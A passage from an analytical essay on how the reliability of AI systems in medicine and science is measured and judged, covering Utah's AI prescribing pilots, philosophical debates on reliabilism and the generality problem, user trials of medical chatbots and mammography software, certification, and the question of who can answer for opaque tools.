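A system that passes can still fail later, so somebody has to keep checking it. Utah is trying a version of this ongoing checking with Nolla Health's software, which prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes fairly narrow limits on the software's use. Patients must be adults without severe acne, and the system uses facial photographs and structured clinical data to choose from a set of approved topical treatments.

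Physician review loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own, and each day a physician reviews the decisions it has made. After that, physicians review a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The pilot can add only limited evidence to this. If physicians found no harmful prescriptions among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). With 500 patients, the limit would be about 0.6%, which may be low enough for prescribing acne creams but not for drugs that can kill.

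The weekly samples are meant to catch later changes, but small samples do this slowly. Suppose reviewers check 20 prescriptions a week and normally disagree with 4% of them. If the rate doubled to 8%, they would need to check about 190 prescriptions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That would take between nine and ten weeks.

Utah had already approved a pilot in which software from another company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar plan, in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program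 in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects to designs of this kind in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Some loosening of review is hard to avoid if the software is to save physicians time. But it would make more sense to loosen it because the results are good than because the system has reached its hundredth patient, and to tighten it again whenever the patients, cameras or software change.

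### What reporting standards add

A hospital can compare itself with the original setting only if the developers have described that setting. Medical researchers have three standards for this: TRIPOD+AI for studies of prediction models, SPIRIT-AI for clinical trial plans, and CONSORT-AI for reports of finished trials.

Ratti and Zuchowski drew on all three for the learning ensemble, so the standards call for much of the same information. The standards also call for reports to state whether the inputs are raw or have been processed by a particular manufacturer's software, which a hospital with another brand of scanner needs to know. A report on a skin cancer detector should give the probability at which a doctor should remove the growth. Ratti and Zuchowski think the standards put too little emphasis on the uncertainty of individual outputs.

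The reporting standards improve papers without improving the systems they describe, and they have no effect on a company that publishes nothing. Reporting on Epic's sepsis models has been uneven. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, and their paper is detailed enough for another hospital to find its nearest match among the four sites. The meta-analysis of the first version could list sensitivity and specificity only for the papers that had reported them, and Epic had published a range for the AUC without a single best estimate. For Epic's own tests of the second version, Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company in February 2025, and 731 hospitals were using the model by that August.

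## The range of cases over which reliability is measured

Every reliability figure gives the share of correct outputs over some set of cases, called the range of evaluation, and a different set usually gives a different share. For example, at the same sensitivity, 13% of the alerts from Epic's second sepsis model were right in Michigan and 26% in Oregon, so any figure for how often its alerts are right has to specify which patients it covers.

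Hospitals can deal with this by reporting a figure for each site. The problem is harder for process reliabilists, because if the reliability of a process depends on which cases we count, so does the justification of the beliefs it produces. They therefore need some way to choose the cases.

### One belief and many processes

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman called Smith who looks out of a window and correctly believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and the process behind her belief belongs to any number of types. She formed the belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and from the look of maple leaves, which is probably more so. Because a window pane is solid, she also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction,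 which people can hardly ever do.

Any process of forming a belief belongs to many types, and the generality problem is that reliabilists have to say which type matters. The problem also arises when a doctor believes the "high risk" label a model gives an 82-year-old cancer patient. The doctor is at once believing a computer, believing this particular model, believing a model about someone over 80, and believing a model about someone with cancer.

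Conee and Feldman think a solution needs a general rule for picking the type. Without one, they say, reliabilism is like the theory that the "suitable" type of horse wins races, where people decide which type was suitable after they know the winner. The rule also has to give plausible verdicts, and it can't covertly rely on another theory of justification. For example, a reliabilist could recognise only two types, believing on good evidence and believing on bad evidence, but then whether a belief was justified would depend only on the evidence.

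They considered types from common sense, types from psychology and types that vary with the conversation, and called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". With very narrow types, bad reasoning can count as reliable. Suppose Jones counts the tiny notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm, because he has decided that nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with exactly that look, then the narrow type "seeing this look and believing it's an elm" always produces a true belief, so Jones's numerology counts as a reliable way to identify elms.

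Philosophers have proposed many solutions since. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, says that the relevant type is the exact mental procedure a person followed plus the psychological variables that affected it, such as attention or mood. According to an overview on PhilArchive, it is still undecided whether any of the solutions works.

### Where the original context ends

Even if Lyons is right about processes, a process can succeed in one place and fail in another. Lyons sets this problem aside but gives the example of a process that yields mostly true beliefs "over here by these rocks" and fails a few feet away. It isn't obvious whether such a process is reliable even beside the rocks.

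Ensemble-reliability and use-reliability inherit this problem because both depend on a context, and somebody can describe the same hospital as one context or several. Take the hypothetical model that was right about 95% of patients on surgical wards and 70% on cancer wards, and so 92.5% overall. If its original context is the whole hospital, the model is fairly accurate there, and its results on the cancer wards only slightly lower its ensemble-reliability. If its original context is the surgical wards, the cancer wards are a new context, and the same results are a failure of use-reliability.

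Ratti and Zuchowski give a partial answer by requiring a learning ensemble to have stated boundaries. If developers state these before the test, they can't later choose whichever boundaries make the results look best. But "adults in this hospital" and "adults on surgical wards" are both clear boundaries, and the framework doesn't determine which one a doctor should use for a particular patient.

### Why the range has to be limited

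The philosopher Stefan Buijsman approaches the problem from the other direction, by arguing that the widest range can't be the right one. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it.
2. Counted over all possible inputs, nearly every machine-learning model is unreliable.
3. People nevertheless get justified beliefs from some of these models.
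4. Narrowing the type of process doesn't remove the conflict.
5. So we should count reliability over a smaller range of inputs.

To support the second premise, he points out that most possible images are meaningless static, which a typical image classifier will still label as some object. Classifiers can also fail on realistic images. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested a classifier on images of vehicles in many different poses. It got all the usual poses right but 97% of all the poses tested wrong, labelling a scooter doing a wheelie a parachute and an overturned school bus a snowplough. That was an old model, and current ones may do much better on unusual poses. The argument needs only the weaker claim that a model can be very good on ordinary inputs and bad on the rest.

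The 97% figure also depends on counting every pose equally. Hardly anyone photographs an upside-down bus, so if we weight the poses by how often they occur, the classifier could be right nearly all the time. A reliabilist who counts only the cases a model is given in use could therefore reject the second premise.

Buijsman's other main example is harder to avoid in this way. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified people as men or women from photos of their faces. Accuracy was about 99% for light-skinned men and as low as 65% for dark-skinned women, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are historical, but the faces were ordinary, and companies meant the software for everyone. If half the photos came from each of these groups, overall accuracy would be about 82%, which greatly understates accuracy for the men and overstates it for the women.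 Buijsman thinks a user could be justified in believing the output for a light-skinned man but not for a dark-skinned woman. A single accuracy figure for the software can't reflect that difference, and the underdiagnosis rates for chest X-rays raise the same difficulty.

### Using addition to multiply

Buijsman argues that, under most solutions to the generality problem, we can't keep the full range of cases and instead narrow the process from "believing the software" to, say, "believing the software about a light-skinned man". These solutions, including Lyons's, define a process by what happens in the believer's mind. A user who sees only the output goes through the same mental steps whoever is in the photo, so the process type stays broad.

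The philosopher James Beebe offers a solution that does allow narrower types. On his view, we should divide a type whenever some factor F changes the probability of a true belief, that is, whenever

P(true | process and F) ≠ P(true | process),

and stop only when no such factor remains. Critics have objected that this goes on for too long, and Lyons gives a neat example. Suppose someone multiplies two numbers by adding them. For positive whole numbers this works only if mn = m + n, which rearranges to (m − 1)(n − 1) = 1, so both numbers have to be 2. The success rate depends on which numbers we allow:

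| Numbers allowed | Possible pairs | Pairs with the right answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 to 3 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Only 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Each restriction changes the success rate, so Beebe's rule requires another division, until we reach the process "add the numbers when both are 2", which never fails. A person who works out 2 × 2 this way would then have a justified belief, even though adding is a hopeless way to multiply. If we narrow every process like this, each type ends up with only true beliefs or only false ones. "Justified" then means the same as "true", and nobody could have a justified false belief.

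But narrowing the range can cause the same problem. If we count only the case 2 × 2, the broad process "add to multiply" is also right every time. Buijsman accepts this, and says the range must have some minimum size and we must choose it without looking at where the process succeeds. These requirements are sensible, but they would solve the problem for narrow processes equally well. "Believing the software about faces like this one" and "believing the software, counted over faces like this one" give the same success rate. The hard part in both cases is saying what "like this one" means.

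### Counting similar cases

Buijsman suggests two restrictions. The first concerns the content of the belief. If an image classifier reports a hammer, we should look at how it does with hammers, since a model can be good at recognising hammers and bad at recognising printers. He would count both the images it labels "hammer" and the hammers it misses.

Counting the misses seems wrong for this purpose. In the invented results for the sepsis model, 80 of the 150 flagged patients developed sepsis, and the model missed another 20. Buijsman's range would contain both the flagged and the missed patients, 170 in all, giving a success rate of 47%, while the precision is 53%. But when a doctor believes a patient's "high risk" label, the model's failure to flag somebody else can't make that belief false. The misses are relevant to the belief that an unflagged patient is safe.

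The second restriction is that the inputs should be similar to the actual one. Buijsman mentions a measure that Wachter and colleagues used in 2017 for the distance between two inputs, x and x′:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each feature k, we divide the difference between the two inputs by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature usually varies, and then add up the results. If the median absolute deviation is 10 beats a minute for heart rate and 0.5 degrees for temperature, two patients who differ by 20 beats and 1.5 degrees are 20/10 + 1.5/0.5 = 5 units apart. Without the division, heart rate would account for 20 of the 21.5 units, and a high fever would hardly affect the distance.

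This makes "similar" precise, but somebody still has to choose the features, their weights and the greatest distance that counts as similar. Suppose the current patient is on the cancer ward. If the measure weights the ward heavily, the similar patients will mostly have cancer, and the success rate will be close to 70%. If it uses only age, heart rate and temperature, most of the similar patients may come from the surgical wards, and the rate could be above 90%. The doctor's belief might be justified on one measure and unjustified on the other.

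Pixel-by-pixel distance, the obvious measure for images, is often a bad measure of how similar two situations are. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel in a chest X-ray changes, although the situation is almost the same, and that if a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of one from a patient with COVID-19, the distance between the two images is zero even though only one of the patients has the disease.

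To choose a good measure, a hospital would have to know which differences affect the model's accuracy. This is the extrapolator's circle again. The hospital could learn some of this from past results, but then it would be choosing the range by looking at where the model succeeds. A reasonable compromise is to choose the measure using one set of past patients and calculate the success rate on another. If the model did well in a range only by luck, it would probably do worse there on the second set. This wouldn't rule out the range "both numbers are 2", so the minimum size is still necessary.

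Narrowing the range also makes the estimate of reliability less precise, even though the narrower range may be more relevant to the current patient. If only 100 of 10,000 test patients resemble the current patient, the margin of error for those 100 is about 14 percentage points, ten times the margin for the whole test.

Buijsman adds that success over the range should not be accidental. He discusses a case from David Henderson and Terence Horgan, in which Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now believes that every yellow building is a barn. This happens to be true in the area where she is. Her judgments there are always correct, but she doesn't seem justified, because she is in that area by luck. A model trained on similar cases doesn't succeed by luck in this way, because training adjusted it to succeed on them.

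Buijsman leaves a full account of accidental success for later work, but he seems to need one because models can learn shortcuts. Training also adjusted the COVID-19 detectors to succeed on images from their own sources, so their success on similar images was in one sense no accident, even though much of it came from features such as the markers on the X-rays. Whether these detectors count as unreliable therefore also depends on the choice of measure, because the range would have to include X-rays of the same patients with different markers.

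### Fake barns and nearby errors

Vandenburgh thinks people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that justification is the wrong standard. On this view, a high success rate isn't enough for knowledge. For example, if one company runs 80% of the buses in a city, a court that blamed it for every bus crash would usually be right, but wouldn't know which company caused any particular crash.

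According to Vandenburgh, safety is missing. A belief is safe if it is true in every nearby possible situation in which the person still holds it, so they could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true but unsafe belief, because a minute later they would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

The best-known example is Goldman's fake barn case of 1976. A man drives through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. His eyesight is fine, and his belief is true, but he could easily have been looking at a fake. Many philosophers conclude that he doesn't know it's a barn.

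Vandenburgh describes a COVID-19 detector that can't tell COVID-19 from SARS, a related disease. Suppose it flags 90% of patients with each disease and nobody else. In a hospital with one SARS patient for every 1,000 COVID-19 patients, about 0.1% of the patients it flags have SARS. With one SARS patient for every four COVID-19 patients, 20% do. In the second hospital, even the correct labels are unsafe, because any of those patients could easily have had SARS. Similarly, Vandenburgh thinks an attacker's ability to fool a model matters only if an attack is fairly likely where people use it. Someone could fool visitors to a zoo by painting mules to look like zebras, but visitors to ordinary zoos can still recognise zebras.

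Safety doesn't require a model to ignore every irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and is also given an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. The model calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is more than 0.5. z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1. So y affects the calculation but never the answer, and the model is always right.

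This is a useful way to separate harmless features from harmful ones, but it doesn't avoid the problem of the range. Vandenburgh suggests that a situation might count as nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. That probability depends on which patients we consider. If the SARS patients are all on one ward, labels on the other wards could be safe. Likewise, the driver's belief may be unsafe if we consider the whole county, but safe if we consider only his own road and all the barns there are real.

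Safety is also a very strict standard for a prediction. A "high risk" label from the sepsis model would hardly ever let a doctor know that the patient will develop sepsis, but knowing that the risk is raised may be reason enough to order a blood test.

### Agents that do well at some tasks

Buijsman's examples are several years old, but newer and much more capable systems are uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company's researchers hand tasks to AI agents, which carry out long pieces of work by themselves. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded without human help at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them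 to users. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the best agents also perform poorly on open-ended research problems.

A researcher measuring the agents' overall reliability could get almost any success rate between these figures by changing the mix of tasks. If 20% of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, the overall success rate would be about 36%. If 60% were monitoring, it would be about 57%, even though the agents would be no better at either kind of task.

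Something like this may have affected OpenAI's main result. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over that period, so the rise could come from better agents, better choices about what to give them, or both. Choosing tasks better helps a researcher deciding whether to rely on an agent, but it gives no reason to expect more success on the tasks that people have stopped delegating.

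Unlike the user of the face software, the researcher can tell what kind of task it is before the agent starts, and so can look up the rate for monitoring or for serving code instead of an overall average. But these rates don't give the probability that an agent's work is right when the agent reports that it has finished. An agent that fails at 75% of its tasks but always reports the failure would never give the researcher a false belief about whether the work was done. To measure the reliability of believing the agents' reports, OpenAI would have to take only the tasks that the agents reported completing and check how many were complete.

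## The people who act on the output

The same output can lead different people to different beliefs. Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a bomb-laboratory robot that the German project KIARA is developing. The operator's screen labels the objects in the robot's camera view, for example as "door, 100%". A police officer new to the robot could take this to mean that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the software's limits would be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability belongs to the whole process that ends in a person's belief, so the same label can be part of a reliable process in an expert and an unreliable one in a novice.

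An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the robot labels 1,000 objects "door, 100%", and 900 of them are doors. Of the 1,000 objects, 180 have reflective surfaces, and only 100 of those are doors. A novice believes every label and is right 90% of the time. An expert withholds judgement about the reflective objects and believes the other 820 labels, of which 800, or about 98%, are right. The drawback is that the expert forms no belief about 100 real doors.

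Schmidt and Blatt call the match between outputs and facts "computer reliability", and the reliability of the beliefs that people form from the outputs "human-computer reliability". In the example, computer reliability is 90% for both people. A system can also work as intended and still mislead its users. KIARA's robot maps only radiation from solid objects, and gamma rays can hide alpha or beta rays. An officer who assumes an unmarked area is safe could be badly wrong.

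Ratti and Zuchowski define ensemble-reliability and use-reliability by the system's outputs, which makes both closer to computer reliability. They do, however, count the users' expertise as support for use-reliability. Suppose a hospital gives the sepsis model to newly qualified nurses instead of senior doctors. If "adequate" outputs only have to be correct, the system is as use-reliable as before. If they have to help patients, the nurses' use of the system is a new context, and the old test scores aren't enough to tell whether it will work for them.

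### Testing systems together with their users

Chatbot users also affect computer reliability, because they write the input. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

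The models did much better when the researchers gave them the full scenario than when participants consulted them:

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time, while the people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

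The first drop in the table seems to come largely from what participants left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

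The second drop happened because participants couldn't pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Participants' final answers were right for 38.7% of the conditions they listed, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that names more has more chances to match. The models also date from 2024, and people may do better with current ones. The more lasting lesson is that simulated patients and exam questions were poor guides to how real people did. When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant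 condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on each scenario had no relationship to those of real people. Models also scored above 80% on exam questions for some topics where participants scored below 20%.

Users with medical training may benefit more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. The cases and scoring were different, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to training.

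Trials with real patients are harder to interpret. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half had a version of GPT-4o that read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the others.

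The two groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The trial also produced evidence closer to what reliabilists care about. In 2,000 consultations that experts reviewed, clinicians with the model had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. However, they could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so a better note doesn't prove that the clinician had a better-founded belief.

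The most encouraging large trial, Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, used the software for a narrower job. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The first analysis, in 2023, covered 80,033 women. Ratti and Zuchowski describe it in their earlier draft as finding similar detection rates with much less work for radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* puts the reduction in workload at 44%.

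Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give the final results for 105,934 women:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The 12% reduction in the headlines could therefore be due to chance.

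The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers and missed about 80 with AI, compared with about 260 and 90 without it. So most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from fewer turning up later. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

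Neither group tested the software alone, so the trial measured the reliability of people and software working together. A clinic that replaced all its radiologists with the same software could not rely on these results.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

People who work with a system may accept its output too readily, even with good reason to doubt it (automation bias), or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). Steyvers and Kumar, whom Schmidt and Blatt cite, trace such mistakes to users' incomplete or distorted ideas of how a system works.

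How much each does to reliability depends on how good the system is. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time without help, and that the doctor's mistakes are independent of the system's. The share of correct final answers would be:

| | System is right 90% of the time | System is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor always follows the system | 90% | 60% |
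| Doctor always ignores the system | 80% | 80% |
| Doctor knows who is right whenever they disagree | 98% | 92% |

If a doctor always follows the system, human-computer reliability equals computer reliability. This helps while the system works well, but if the hospital changes its blood analyser and the system gets worse, the doctor's answers get worse by the same amount. A doctor who always ignores the system avoids this problem but gains nothing from an ensemble-reliable system. The last row is an ideal that nobody reaches, and Bean and colleagues' participants were far from it.

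Their trial showed small signs of both attitudes. When asked to justify their choices, two participants seem to have treated the model like a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant apparently held back information to test the model's suggestions.

The Kenyan trial has better evidence about rejected advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red signal, meaning a critical concern. It rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's decision about the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

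Agweyu and colleagues don't say in their main text how many of those 716 cases were rejections of sound advice, but we can work out a minimum. The clinician followed the advice fully in at most 195 of them, and at most 82 involved advice that the panel hadn't rated as safe. That leaves at least 439 cases, out of 1,000, in which a clinician didn't fully follow sound advice and had no good reason.

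This need not be aversion to machines, since the clinicians may have been short of time or known things about the patient that weren't in the notes. A test of the outputs alone would have given the system a good score even though its advice often had little effect. Making clinicians obey every red signal would have solved that problem, but they would then also have followed the 42 pieces of bad advice.

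### Why users need somebody else to check

Doctors rarely see enough outcomes to learn from experience how far to trust a system. At the Swedish rates, a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms could expect about eight interval cancers with the software and nine without it. The radiologist might not hear about a case for two years, and the difference in rates wasn't statistically significant even in a trial of 105,934 women. Members of the public can learn even less from experience, because they often don't know what the right answer was.

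Users usually can't inspect the system either. Schmidt and Blatt note that hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's software, and outsiders can't see how good their work was or how they tested it. The police officer needs testimony from someone better placed to judge, but non-experts have difficulty choosing the right expert.

Schmidt and Blatt therefore want certifiers to do most of this work. These institutions would assess systems by recognised standards, under the supervision of other experts. Schmidt and Blatt think people in liberal democracies are mostly justified in trusting such institutions, because free speech lets critics expose misconduct.

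Certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model. It lists the system's main parts and how they interact, the crucial design choices, the problems the developers expect in particular uses, and what they have done about them. A construction model overlaps heavily with a learning ensemble, and it requires some knowledge of the system's inner workings, though much less than explaining each output would. For a radiation map, the certifier would also check that officers' training covers what the map can't show, and might run something like a clinical trial.

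The trials suggest that a certificate should name the users as well as the software. A certifier who tested Bean and colleagues' models without users would have found that they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, and might have approved them for public use. Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the models was ready for direct patient care, and recommended testing with real users before any release.

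Certification also takes time, and developers may replace a model before testing is finished. The Kenyan trial ended in July 2025 and was published in June 2026, and Agweyu and colleagues expected newer versions to perform better. Sometimes there is no certifier. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that their system was outside its remit.

Certifiers' judgements also have to be reliable. To check this, somebody would have to count how many approved systems later fail, and a certifier paid by the companies it assesses has little reason to do so.

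### Who can answer for an opaque tool

Scientists have long faced a similar problem with each other's work. A biologist may depend on a colleague's statistics without being able to check them. Many social epistemologists, who study how people gain knowledge from and with others, hold that science can work this way only because scientists trust each other. Koskinen calls this the necessary trust view. It concerns trust in the fuller, moral sense, and peer review and other checks give the biologist grounds for that trust.

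Koskinen accepts this view and argues that opaque AI doesn't fit it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists may depend on work they can't check only if someone they have good reason to trust can take responsibility for it.
2. To take full responsibility for an instrument, a person has to understand how it works.
3. Nobody can fully understand how an essentially opaque AI system works.
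4. So nobody can take full responsibility for such a system, and scientists who depend on it do so blindly.

Ordinary instruments don't raise this problem, because an astronomer who doesn't understand a telescope can trust the engineers who do. As an example of what can go wrong with AI, Koskinen describes a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it. The researchers who designed the patch could only suggest why it worked.

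Koskinen thinks computational reliabilism describes well how scientists actually use opaque systems, but says it ignores the difference between trust and reliance. She also considers treating a scientist and an AI system as a single extended agent, which would make the system's opacity no stranger than that of the scientist's own brain. She doubts that this works, because a scientific claim needs a public justification, not just a process in someone's head, and there may be no such justification for an opaque system's output.

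Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects the second premise. He points out that parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, even though they don't fully understand why the child does things. Peters thinks developers can likewise be responsible for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. He adds that Koskinen's standard could excuse companies from responsibility for their own products.

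The example of the child supports only part of this. Paying for a broken window doesn't enable a parent to vouch for what the child says about how it broke. Scientists need someone who can vouch for a result, as well as someone to blame if it is wrong.

Peters' other, more relevant example is that researchers don't fully know what led them to their own conclusions, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations after the fact. Software can produce similar explanations for a model's outputs. But if a mathematician finds a proof in a dream, other people can still check the proof. An explanation that certain pixels influenced a diagnosis lets them check something about the model, but may give them little independent evidence about the patient.

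According to Peters in *Living with Uncertainty*, Koskinen replied that developers can't be epistemically responsible for opaque processing and that explanation software doesn't provide public reasons. Peters defends the opposite view on both points, and also suggests that requiring full transparency before scientists trust an output may be unusually demanding.

*Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann 2025) offers AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts protein shapes, as a counterexample from scientific practice. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without anyone understanding everything it has learned, as long as trustworthy researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable in the relevant context.

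This seems the best reply, and it keeps more of the necessary trust view than it first appears to. Scientists still have to trust people, but those people are the system's testers. A tester can take responsibility for choosing the test proteins fairly and reporting the failures, and other scientists can repeat the test. Certifiers would have the same role for doctors and police officers.

However, testers can vouch mainly for a model's reliability on cases like those they tested, while an engineer who understands a telescope can often work out how it will behave in new conditions. Ortmann's reply is therefore stronger for ensemble-reliability than for use-reliability.

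Koskinen also argues that scientists have to trust their colleagues to have made acceptable value judgements, such as how many false alarms to tolerate in order to miss fewer cases. Developers can answer for a cut-off that they chose, but training can also produce trade-offs that nobody chose, as when the chest X-ray networks missed more illness in women and in younger patients. Until someone measured the errors for each group, a developer could have vouched in good faith for the networks' average performance without knowing about the difference.

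## Rare serious errors and how reliable is reliable enough

Average performance can also hide a single terrible error. Suppose the sepsis model has labelled 10,000 patients and got 9,500 right. If it then gives a dying patient the lowest possible risk score, its success rate falls only from 95% to 94.99%, but the hospital might well stop using it. According to Durán, Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that reliabilists can't make sense of this reaction, because they count errors without weighing how bad they are. Humphreys called such cases statistically insignificant but serious errors, or SIS-errors. He held that an algorithm that makes one no longer provides a basis for knowledge, however good its record.

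Humphreys gave no rule for deciding which errors are serious, and Durán leaves this to the relevant community. An error can be serious because it is bizarre or because it is harmful. If an image classifier calls a bus a parachute, it probably doesn't recognise buses the way people assumed, even if nobody gets hurt. A reliabilist who thinks of reliability as a disposition can take this into account, since the error is evidence of how the system would behave in untested cases. Missing a case of sepsis may be an ordinary mistake that doctors also make, but it can kill the patient. It needn't reveal anything new about the model, but it may change people's minds about whether the model is worth using.

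### Two failures that may not have been rare

Durán's main example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a unit that measured the rocket's movements. About 37 seconds after launch, its software tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 32,767. The number was too large, so the unit shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly.

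Durán counts the Ariane 5 failure as statistically insignificant because the software had worked for Ariane 4 and in all the testing for Ariane 5. But the Board found that nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory, and later simulations reproduced the failure. The software would presumably have failed every time on that trajectory. This was a failure of use-reliability because the software's good record came from a different rocket. An engineer who counted only flights like the planned one would have found no successes.

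The other example is a patient called Kathryn, whom NarxCare rated as a high risk for opioid misuse. *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi 2023) describes how a hospital gave her opioids for severe abdominal pain caused by endometriosis but discharged her a couple of days later without explanation, and how her gynaecologist stopped treating her. Durán attributes the score to drugs for her pets, which the system listed under her name. In an article in the AI Incident Database, the journalist Maia Szalavitz says more cautiously that the dogs' prescriptions seem to have raised the score by making Kathryn look as if she were collecting drugs from several doctors. In her original report, also in the database, Szalavitz mentions that Kathryn also had a benzodiazepine prescription, and that combining such drugs with opioids is a known risk factor for overdose.

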